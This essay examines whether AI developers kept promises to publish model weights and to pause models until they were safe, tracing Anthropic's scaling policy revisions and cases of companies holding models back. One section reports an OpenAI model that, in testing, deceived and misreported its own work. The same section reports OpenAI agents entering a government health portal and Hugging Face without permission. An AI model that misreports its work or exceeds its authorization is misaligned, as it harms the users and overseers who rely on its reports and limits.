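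OpenAI also made a new promise in the GPT-4 report, saying it planned to give further technical details to outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh secrecy against the scientific value of openness. It named neither the parties nor a date, so the promise is very hard to check.

OpenAI kept publishing some smaller models. In September 2022, for example, it released the code and weights of Whisper, which turns speech into text. It was secretive mostly about its large language models, which brought in most of its revenue.

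### OpenAI's partial return

In January 2025 Altman became the first OpenAI leader to say publicly that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source and needed a different strategy. He wrote this while answering questions on Reddit, and added that not everyone at the company agreed and that changing the strategy wasn't the top priority. Eleven days earlier, the Chinese developer DeepSeek had published the weights of R1, a strong reasoning model.

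On 31 March Altman promised an open-weight model "in the coming months". In June he postponed it to later in the summer, and in July he postponed it again, with no new date, so that OpenAI could run more safety tests. He explained that nobody can pull weights back once they are out. People who want open weights should accept a short delay for testing, even if a cynic could suspect an excuse, and the July delay lasted only a few weeks.

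On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Both are under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that allows almost any use, including commercial use.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes what OpenAI did with the extra time. The company retrained the larger model to be as good as possible at dangerous tasks in biology and computer hacking, as a hostile user might. Even then, the model stayed below the level that OpenAI's own framework calls "High". OpenAI was assessing its own model, although it asked outside experts to review the method.

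This reversal was real but limited. In OpenAI's own tests, the larger model was roughly as good at reasoning as o4-mini, one of its smaller commercial models. Two days after publishing it, OpenAI launched the stronger GPT-5 and kept that model's weights private. In October 2025 it released two more open-weight models, for identifying harmful content. None of these releases came with a promise to publish OpenAI's best model.

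### Meta's case for open weights

Meta was more cautious at first than its later reputation suggests. In February 2023 it offered the first LLaMA model to approved researchers for non-commercial use, but somebody posted the weights online within about a week. Llama 2, released in July 2023, was free for most businesses, though companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission. Llama 3 followed in April 2024.

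That month Mark Zuckerberg said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, would "hopefully" come out later in the year. Meta released it on 23 July as an updated version called Llama 3.1. The same day, Zuckerberg published a letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), which is the closest Meta has come to a general promise of openness.

Most of the letter is an argument about Meta's interests. Zuckerberg expected AI to stay very competitive, so publishing any one model would not give away "a massive advantage" (quoted in Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?*). He wrote that Llama would have to be "open generation after generation" to become the industry standard. He also pointed out that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so giving them away cost it no revenue.

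Zuckerberg also made a safety argument in the letter. If everyone has models of a similar generation, he reasoned, governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to keep bad actors in check. This depends on defence being at least as easy as attack when both sides have the same model. That may hold for finding and fixing software flaws, but it seems much less likely for biological weapons, because a government with more computers still cannot vaccinate a population overnight.

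Zuckerberg wrote in a letter that Meta was "committed to open source AI" and described it as a platform that would last. A start-up choosing which model to build on would naturally have taken this as an invitation to rely on future Llama models. But most of the letter explains why openness was good for Meta at the time, so readers could watch whether those reasons still held. The technology writer M.G. Siegler thought the letter's point about competition was a good one for that stage of the race, but he expected the race to slow down eventually.

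Zuckerberg had also stated reservations on the podcast in April. The Decoder's *Why Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg is willing to give away* reports that he was willing to open even a model that cost $10 billion, provided that it passed safety tests and that opening it helped everyone involved. He also said that Meta had not committed to releasing everything it made. The July letter, which far more people read, did not repeat that statement.

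### How Meta closed its flagship

Meta released two Llama 4 models in April 2025 and previewed a much larger one, Behemoth, which it said was still in training. Outside developers reasonably expected to get Behemoth's weights too, but Meta replaced the Llama line without releasing them. Meta had not explicitly promised to publish Behemoth, so it disappointed developers but did not break a commitment.

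On 30 July 2025 Zuckerberg published a memo on "superintelligence", meaning AI that is more capable than people. He warned in it that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", as Fortune reported. Asked about this on an earnings call the same day, he said the company's thinking hadn't particularly changed, since it had always opened some models and kept others closed.

This was true but incomplete, because the reasons had changed. Zuckerberg told investors that some models were now so big that few outsiders could use them, and wondered whether publishing them was "primarily helping competitors". A year earlier, he had dismissed the worry about competitors, and Meta had published a 405-billion-parameter model that few outsiders could run. Engadget concluded that Zuckerberg seemed to be preparing to make Meta less open, and Meta did become less open.

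On 8 April 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, the unit it had set up under Alexandr Wang. The team had rebuilt Meta's AI from scratch over nine months. The Next Web's *Meta’s Muse Spark is here* (2026) describes the model's closed weights as a break with the Llama tradition. Meta said only that it "may open-source future versions", as Open Magazine's *Meta Unveils Muse Spark as Mark Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI Reset* puts it.

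Meta could have cited safety as a reason for withholding Muse Spark's weights. Its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, concludes that Meta's safeguards reduced catastrophic risks to acceptable levels "for release in Meta AI", the company's own chatbot. That conclusion does not cover publishing the weights, because anyone who downloads a model can run it without the safeguards around Meta's service.

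But safety is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In October, six months later, Meta published the weights of a newer version of the same model after some extra safety training. If that training was enough, similar training might have been enough in April. Zuckerberg's more general reservation in 2024, that Meta would not necessarily release everything, fits the decision better.

Meta published no new open language model for sixteen months, from April 2025 to August 2026. For developers who had built on Llama, it made little difference whether Meta was breaking a promise or acting on a reservation it had stated.

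### How Meta reopened it, and what it kept back

Meta returned to open weights on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model released under Apache 2.0. Meta trained it using data from the closed Muse Spark models and compressed it to fit in under 20 gigabytes of memory, so it runs on a good personal computer, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026).

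The more valuable promise that day was to open the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2, which Nolan (2026), in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*, describes as Meta's most advanced model on the market at the time. Zuckerberg told the journalist Alex Heath that Meta was "very close to having substantially stronger models" (*Zuckerberg on his pro-AI manifesto*, Heath, 2026). He meant this as a reason to publish the essay then, so that people would know Meta's values before the models arrived. It also implied that Spark 1.2 might not be Meta's best model for long.

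Meta published the weights as Muse Spark Open on 15 October, under the new Muse Model License, which is stricter than Apache 2.0. Riley (2026) summarises the terms in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*. Developers pay nothing to adapt the model or build it into their own software. A company that sells the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement with Meta once its gross revenue exceeds $20 million over twelve months. Products based on the model must carry a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label, and the licence prohibits military and critical-infrastructure uses.

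By Meta's own measurements, Muse Spark Open was a substantial release. It scored 61.8 on JobBench, a test of AI agents, about twice as much as Inkling, an open model from the American company Thinking Machines Lab. But on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a coding test, it scored 76.4, while the Chinese open model Kimi K3 scored 85. Meta therefore gave up less by publishing its model, because programmers could already download a better one for coding for free.

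In August, Meta promised to release the weights of what was then its best model. Shortly before it published them, it launched a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, and kept it closed. According to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026), Wang explained that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance.

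Meta didn't breach a commitment, and Zuckerberg had been open about the limits. In a September interview, described in The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*, he criticised laboratories that train advanced models and don't release them, then said of Meta, "It's not that everything we do is open source either." The two remarks are compatible, because he was objecting to companies that offer nobody their best models, and Meta did launch Muse Wonder as a product. But Wang's statement is best read as replacing the policy in the 2024 letter that each new generation would be open.

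Meta's independent directors now approve its release criteria, but Heath notes that Zuckerberg's special voting shares give him effective control over who sits on the board. Nothing in Meta's announcement suggests that these directors could make the company publish weights it would prefer to keep private.

### xAI and Mistral

In March 2024, xAI kept an unusually precise promise of openness. Musk, who had criticised OpenAI for closing its models, announced on a Monday that xAI would publish Grok that week, and xAI released the weights of Grok-1 under the Apache 2.0 licence that Sunday.

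At the launch of Grok 3 in February 2025, Musk said that xAI's general approach was to open the previous version once the next one was fully out. He said it would open Grok 2 when Grok 3 was stable, probably within a few months. In August 2025, xAI released the weights of Grok 2, in a version that Musk called Grok 2.5, under a stricter licence that bars people from using the model to train other AI systems.

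xAI had already launched Grok 4 in July. Under Musk's rule, it should have opened Grok 3 soon afterwards, once Grok 4 had settled down. Musk instead said in August that xAI would open Grok 3 in about six months, which meant around February 2026, some seven months after Grok 4's launch. Musk could argue from the phrases "general approach" and "fully out" that xAI had not broken the rule, but a rule that allowed a seven-month delay seems to have committed xAI to very little.

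The French developer Mistral has been more consistent, mainly because it promised less. When it published its first model in September 2023, it wrote that it would release strong open models while also building a business on proprietary ones. It has done both ever since. Some of its supporters were upset when it launched Mistral Large as a closed model in February 2024, but Mistral had already told them about its commercial plan.

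Mistral has sometimes opened its larger models later. In May 2025, when it launched a closed model called Medium 3, it hinted that its next large model would be open and would arrive within weeks. Mistral Large 3 did come out with open weights, under Apache 2.0, but not until December. In October 2026 Kitson reported that Mistral had released Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, to challenge the Chinese developers who dominate open-weight AI.

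### Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot

DeepSeek has made the plainest promise of the Chinese developers. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the business publication 36Kr in July 2024 that the company would not go closed-source. Liang thought secrecy protected it from competitors only temporarily, and that a strong technical community around DeepSeek mattered more. The company published R1 under the permissive MIT licence in January 2025. In August 2026 Nolan still counted DeepSeek among the open developers whose models were getting close to the best American ones.

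So far DeepSeek has kept its promise of openness, but it is a research company backed by a hedge fund and has had less need than OpenAI to earn money from each model. The promise will be harder to keep if the company ever depends on selling access to a model that nobody else can match.

Moonshot went in the opposite direction from OpenAI. Its early Kimi models were closed, but it switched to open weights with Kimi K2 in July 2025. Moonshot allowed almost any use of K2 but required the largest commercial products to display the model's name. In 2026 it published Kimi K3, which beat Muse Spark Open at coding. Moonshot had made no earlier promise of openness, and its example shows that developers can become more open as their models improve.

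Alibaba's case is closer to Mistral's. In September 2025 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that the company had chosen an open path for its Qwen models and wanted them to become the Android of AI, a reference to Google's widely used phone software. That month it also launched its largest model, Qwen3-Max, with closed weights. Alibaba was still publishing strong models in 2026, and Riley lists Qwen3.8 among the open Chinese models that did better than Meta's on the coding test. Wu described the strategy in general terms, so Alibaba can publish most of its models and withhold the top one without contradicting him.

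### The letter of July 2026

Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft were among 25 companies that signed a letter defending open-weight AI, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", on Friday 24 July 2026. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed over the weekend. By Monday, Anthropic was the only major American developer that had not signed, according to *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (Constantin, 2026).

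David Sacks, an investor who had advised the Trump administration on AI, wrote that the whole technology industry except Anthropic had "come out in favor of open source AI". The signatures support that claim, but the signatories' products largely don't. OpenAI and Google kept the weights of their best models private. On the day Meta signed, its flagship model was closed, and Muse Glimmer would not be released for more than two weeks.

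A company can sincerely want open weights to stay legal without being obliged to release the weights of its next model. A firm such as Nvidia also has a commercial reason to defend open weights, because it sells the chips that open models run on. Signing therefore gives outsiders little reason to expect any particular release. Outsiders can also learn little from Anthropic's refusal, because the company has built its business on closed models and has not promised to publish their weights.

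In the table, a promise that the developer had already replaced in public counts as a revision.

| Developer | What it said | What it did | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Everything it develops will be available to everyone (Altman, 2015) | Kept the weights of GPT-3 and later flagships private | Revision, through the 2018 Charter |
| OpenAI | Will publish less for safety and security reasons (2018) | Withheld GPT-4's details, mainly because of competition | Went further than the reservation |
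| OpenAI | An open-weight model in the coming months (March 2025) | Published gpt-oss in August 2025 | Kept, after two delays |
| Meta | Llama will be "open generation after generation" (July 2024) | Replaced Llama with the closed Muse Spark in April 2026 | Use of a reservation from April 2024 |
| Meta | Weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2 in the coming weeks (August 2026) | Published them on 15 October 2026 | Kept, under a restrictive licence |
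| xAI | Opens each version once the next is fully out (February 2025) | Opened Grok 2.5 in August 2025 and postponed Grok 3 | Closest to a breach, then a revision |
| Mistral | Open models alongside commercial ones (2023) | Has published some large models and sold others | Use of a reservation made at the start |
| DeepSeek | Will not go closed (July 2024) | Was still publishing weights in 2026 | Kept so far |
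| Alibaba | An open path for Qwen (September 2025) | Publishes many models but closed Qwen3-Max | Too vague to break |

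## What became of promises to hold a model back until it was safe?

In September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause its work if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, before it had needed to pause for any model. It still delayed a new model that November, two months after OpenAI cancelled one. The companies' published rules probably didn't require either decision.

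### How a promise to pause works

A promise to hold a model back usually commits the developer to pause if the model reaches a capability threshold before the required safeguard is ready. The threshold might be the ability to help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. The safeguard might be a filter that blocks requests for such help, plus enough security to stop criminals from stealing the model's weights.

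Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) was the first framework of this kind. In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. It placed its model at the time, Claude 2, at ASL-2 because the model showed early signs of dangerous abilities but did not yet pose a significant risk of catastrophe. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help.

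Each level came with two sets of safeguards. Anthropic needed the containment measures, mostly about security, before it could train or even store a model at that level, because a thief could misuse a model that Anthropic had never sold. It needed the deployment measures before anyone, including its own staff, used the model. For ASL-3, world-class experts would have to try to get seriously dangerous help from the model and fail.

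A developer can't test a model continuously during training, so the model might acquire a dangerous ability between tests. To get a warning before that happened, Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of computing power that also counts improvements in training methods. It intended models to trigger the tests while they still needed about six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. A model that narrowly avoided triggering a test would therefore have at most about two-thirds of the effective compute needed to become dangerous by the next test.

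If a model triggered a test before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If so, it could write a better test, update the policy and continue. Otherwise it would not resume until it had defined the next safety level and put the containment measures in place. If the model had already passed the danger threshold, Anthropic would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

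### What Anthropic told people in 2023

Anthropic presented the pause as central to the policy. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its statement for the British government, calls the commitment to pause perhaps "the most notable aspect of the RSP" and says the company is adopting the policy "unilaterally". Anthropic was a little more guarded in its public announcement, writing that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work falls behind. In the policy, it also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

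Version 1.0 had one narrow exception for what other developers might do. Anthropic could loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency", for example if a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and Anthropic's AI could help prevent it. Even then, Anthropic would consult governments first and explain its decision publicly as far as possible.

Anthropic also wrote in a footnote that other companies' language models posing a danger "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to," and said that it wanted to avoid a race to the bottom. A careful reader of the policy in 2023 had good reason to believe that Anthropic would pause even if its competitors didn't.

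### How the terms loosened before 2026

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in October 2024, it kept the main promise but changed the exception to it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still describes "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a 2026 analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic would also have to press the US government to act. In version 1.0, the exception had covered something like a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe, but the new one could cover an ordinary competitor with weaker filters. Anthropic put this change in a footnote, and much of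 the later argument about whether it broke its word is about whether people should have noticed the footnote.

Anthropic also admitted some small breaches in the policy's first year. According to its page of updates to the policy, it finished one round of tests three days late, and in other rounds it omitted some standard techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In one area it hadn't designed its tests to establish the sixfold safety margin, and it conceded that its methods couldn't predict such margins with confidence. These lapses probably did little harm, and Anthropic deserves some credit for reporting them. It then extended the interval between routine tests from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work.

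Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect on 14 May 2025. Eight days later, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, the first model it released with ASL-3 safeguards. It had not established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need them, but it couldn't rule this out. The policy required the company to act as though a model had crossed the threshold for these safeguards unless it could show otherwise.

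In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) says that it developed more accurate filters for dangerous requests in order to comply with the ASL-3 standard. This is the best evidence that the promise changed what Anthropic did. A company that wants to launch a model has a strong reason to build a filter if it has said publicly that it can't launch without one. The filters were ready in time, so Anthropic could keep its promise without pausing.

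But Anthropic had also made the standard easier to meet. Version 2.2 changed only a footnote about who the security measures had to stop. Until then, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. It now excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider compromised by a state, and called the revision minor. The change may well have been realistic, because an expert employee with legitimate access is very hard to stop. But someone who had relied on the March version would have expected more protection than Anthropic provided in May.

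By then, Anthropic had also postponed another part of its original promise. In 2023 it said it would define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In version 2.2 it gave thresholds for the next level but said it planned to explain the safeguards in a future update. The new deadline for explaining them was before Anthropic trained or deployed a model that reached the relevant threshold. It could therefore reach ASL-3 without having said what safeguards the next level would require.

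### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) divides the old requirements into the company's own plans and recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic hopes to follow the recommendations, but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If a careful company pauses while careless ones continue, it argues, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research and influence others. Anthropic wrote that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as Futurism reported. Semafor's *Anthropic eases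 AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic gave further reasons in its announcement. It had expected to be able to tell when a model crossed a threshold, but the science of testing wasn't good enough. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that they were safe, but the tests didn't prove that they were dangerous. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

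Anthropic had hoped that governments would step in once models reached the thresholds, but its case for asking them to was weak because the results were ambiguous. It also found American politics increasingly hostile to regulation. Finally, some of the later safeguards might have been impossible for one company to put in place alone. The research organisation RAND had concluded that security good enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

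The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare a model dangerous, since it would then have to pause, as Williams and Freund explain. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached one of the thresholds in version 2.2, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. But it added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult".

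Version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a much higher one, for models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into a single year. It is only partly fair to suspect Anthropic of removing a rule just before it would have applied, because crossing the old threshold would not have forced a pause by itself. The old rule required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written case that the company had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic had also just published a report on much the same risk for Opus 4.6, although it had decided that the rule didn't apply.

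### What replaced it

Anthropic replaced the pause mainly with a promise to explain itself. It publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals for security and other safety work. It describes these as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". It grades its own progress and says it will try not to weaken goals just because it has failed to reach them.

By 2 April, less than six weeks after publishing the first roadmap, Anthropic had met two of its goals by launching some ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. These were easy goals, since a company can launch a project without achieving anything. Anthropic then replaced the launch goal with more detailed goals for the projects themselves, which will be harder to meet and more informative to outsiders.

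Anthropic also promised a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must cover all the models Anthropic has released, rather than a single model as a system card does, and any internal models that pose significant extra risk. In it, Anthropic must assess the overall danger and say whether the benefits justify it. If Anthropic goes ahead largely because other companies' models are just as risky, it must compare itself with those companies, and its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. In other cases, the chief executive and one designated officer decide.

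Anthropic must get outside review of a report only if the report covers a model that crosses the new AI research threshold and omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. It could therefore go for years without needing a review. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, who must have no financial interest in the company. They can publish their views, apart from confidential details.

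Anthropic's remaining promises to pause are in an appendix on competitors. It promises to delay a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It also promises to delay if all the competitors with such models have strong safeguards and its own are worse. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

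The most likely situation is that Anthropic has several close competitors and at least one of them is careless. In that case, the appendix doesn't require Anthropic to delay anything.

| Version | If safeguards aren't ready | If competitors are less careful |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Pause training or delay deployment | May loosen the rules only in an "extreme emergency" |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards, though temporary measures may fill a gap | May lower safeguards if a competitor passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
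| 3.0 (February 2026) | Delay if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all its close competitors have strong safeguards | May proceed, but must explain its reasons in a Risk Report |

Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May 2026. In version 3.1, it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. This added no commitment, because any company is free to pause. Version 3.2, in April, was more useful because it let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. In version 3.3, Anthropic revised its threshold for models that could help experts develop new biological or chemical weapons.

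### Did Anthropic break its promise?

Anthropic changed the text openly and gave its reasons, so it revised its promise rather than breaking it. That is little comfort to anyone who joined or trusted the company because of its promise to pause. Futurism called the pause Anthropic's "core safety commitment" and suggested that the company might be going the same way as OpenAI.

Williams and Freund were also unhappy at first. They worried that dropping the promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They thought breaking an explicit promise would have caused a scandal, but they expect much less of a reaction if Anthropic admits in a Risk Report that the danger is too high and launches the model anyway. They also feared that other companies would weaken their own promises without offering anything in return.

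They partly changed their minds after studying the policy more closely. They had never thought it likely that Anthropic would really pause, and the exception in version 2.0 already made the promise conditional. Anthropic had kept all its existing safeguards, and no other leading developer published anything quite like the Risk Reports. On balance, they preferred a company that was honest about its limits to one that left in place a promise it wouldn't follow. But they thought Anthropic could have promised more, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, and noted that it still largely assesses its own work.

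In their view, Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it and explained why. But Anthropic could also have promised to wait for a limited time, perhaps three months, if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready. This would not have solved the problem of defending against the most capable states. However, it would have set the company back far less than an indefinite pause, so people would have had more reason to believe the promise. The company would also have had to work on the safeguards with a public deadline in mind.

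The fairest criticism of Anthropic is that it could have said in 2023 that it would pause only if others did. It was already foreseeable that competitors might not pause, and Anthropic had considered that problem and rejected it as an excuse for not pausing. In its favour, the company made the change before it had to choose between pausing and releasing a specific model.

### The same exception at other companies

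In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework under which it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). It must first confirm that the risks have changed and satisfy itself that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment and remain more protective than the other developer.

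These conditions are sensible, and outsiders would at least learn from the announcement that OpenAI had used the clause. The other conditions depend on OpenAI's own judgement. If several developers have a clause like this, one careless launch can allow all of them to weaken their promises at once, and each can truthfully say that it was responding to another developer.

OpenAI published a list of the changes, but it left out at least one, according to Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at the company. The 2023 framework had called for tests on fine-tuned versions of models, meaning versions retrained for a particular purpose, but Adler pointed out that the new one required these tests only for models whose weights OpenAI planned to release. The tests matter because a little retraining can bring out an ability that a model normally refuses to use. OpenAI may have had good reasons for the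 change, but most people learn about revisions from the developer's own list, and anyone who relied on this one would have missed the change.

Google DeepMind made a similar point in February 2025, a year before Anthropic did. In the second version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do little good unless every relevant developer adopted them. It added that its own adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Google DeepMind attracted much less criticism for this than Anthropic did, probably because it had never promised as much.

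Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) reserves its highest level of risk for a model that would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophes on its list. If people can already get the same help from a competitor's model, Meta's model isn't unique, and the threshold may never apply. Meta's promise weakens as other companies release more dangerous models, so Meta needs no escape clause for that level.

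Under all these policies, the developer decides whether its competitors are careless enough for the exception to apply. Outsiders may know which models a competitor has released, but they usually know much less about its security or filters. The developer that wants to use the exception may not know much more.

### OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra

Developers have also held models back when they had commercial reasons to release them. In late September 2026, OpenAI canceled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had built to power ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive in testing than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy than the earlier one but fell short on "staying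 within scope and authorization" and on how it reported its work to users.

OpenAI's models had recently acted without permission. In June, one of its agents gained access to an Australian government health portal, and in July its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had also suspended the training that lets its most capable models use tools. After that, releasing a model that was worse at respecting limits would have been reckless, and customers and regulators would probably have found out.

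The Preparedness Framework probably did not require the cancellation. The April 2025 version tracks dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, computer hacking, and AI research. A tendency to exceed instructions or describe work inaccurately is a different kind of problem. Jain said the model had not met a "bar", but OpenAI had apparently not publicly promised to hold back a model for failing it.

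OpenAI gave up some revenue and the chance to publicize the model at its developer conference, which was about to start. But it still had a new product to sell, because it had released GPT-6 Astra only on 3 September, and by mid-November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra. The cancellation probably delayed it by a few weeks. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to cancel, because a coding assistant that lies about what it has done is less useful to customers. The choice would have been harder if the model had been dangerous to the public but excellent for customers.

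### Anthropic limits Mythos

Anthropic faced something closer to that choice in April 2026. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic decided not to offer it to the general public and gave it to a few dozen organisations to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers found them.

This was a staged release, like GPT-2's in 2019, but it was more expensive because Anthropic already had a large business selling access to its models and was giving up sales of its most capable model to most of its customers. Having a model that others could not buy also brought the company a lot of attention, which partly made up for the lost sales.

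The RSP did not require this either, as Anthropic acknowledged in the model's system card. Version 2.2 had listed hacking as an ability to investigate, and said Anthropic would consider releasing such models only to certain users or in phases. Version 3.0 removed the references to cyber operations, as Williams and Freund noted. About six weeks later, Anthropic withheld a model because of its hacking abilities. Reading the policy would not have told people when Anthropic would hold a model back.

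Anthropic later found a way to sell such models more widely. On 9 November 2026 it released a newer model to everyone as Claude Fable 5.2, with strong safeguards for biology and hacking. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for a version called Mythos 5.2. A restriction is easier to keep if the developer can see how it might end, and here better safeguards gave Anthropic a way to end it.

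### The November 2026 delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several new restrictions and revealed that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), the delay was mainly meant to secure the weights and improve alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend. Amodei said that no security incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

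Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the aim is to make sure safety and security keep up with development. Anthropic set no date for lifting the pause and will judge for itself whether the filters are good enough. It announced the pause three weeks after releasing Fable 5.2, so the lack of a newer model will put it at little disadvantage for some time.

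The third measure is an experiment. Each time Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research into making future models more capable. The wait is meant to slow a process in which each model helps build a better one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

Amodei and the forecasters at the AI Futures Project disagree about how much these steps slow AI development. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. The delay has little effect in their model because Anthropic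 is postponing one training run while its research continues, and that run can use whatever the researchers learn in the meantime.

The two-week wait is a modest rule, but it applies to every model and could have more effect than a dramatic announcement. Lifland's group estimates that if Anthropic kept it up while AI systems took over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates are uncertain because they come from a model of events that haven't happened.

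Amodei and Lifland are also judging the delay by different measures. Waiting six weeks might lose Anthropic a lead, and the customers that come with it, even if dangerous AI arrives almost as soon as it would have otherwise. The delay can therefore do little for public safety and still be fairly good evidence that Anthropic is willing to make a sacrifice.

It isn't clear how much Anthropic sacrificed. Its shares had started trading only on 19 November, after an offering that raised $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). They rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Investors may have thought that caution was good for business, but weekend rumours that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption may have moved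 the price too. One morning's trading isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

The staffing changes may set Anthropic back more than a six-week delay to a training run, because it can make up some of that time later, while engineers working on security are not making the next model more capable. Nolan reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, mostly from the teams that build its models, and was moving more than 100 others.

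Anthropic was also under pressure. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in the preceding months. Just before its shares started trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and on the first day of trading more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters. The delay may have been partly an attempt to win back people whose opinion the company still valued. That wouldn't make the delay insincere, since concern for reputation is supposed to influence what companies do.

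### Restraint that no rule required

The RSP could have required the November delay only if Anthropic had been in one of the situations described in the appendix on competitors, such as having a clear lead with a highly capable model. Amodei's remark that the companies are rarely more than a few months apart makes such a lead unlikely. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also described the company's steps as voluntary and unilateral. Anthropic accepted a short delay alone in November, although it had argued in February that pausing alone could make the world less safe.

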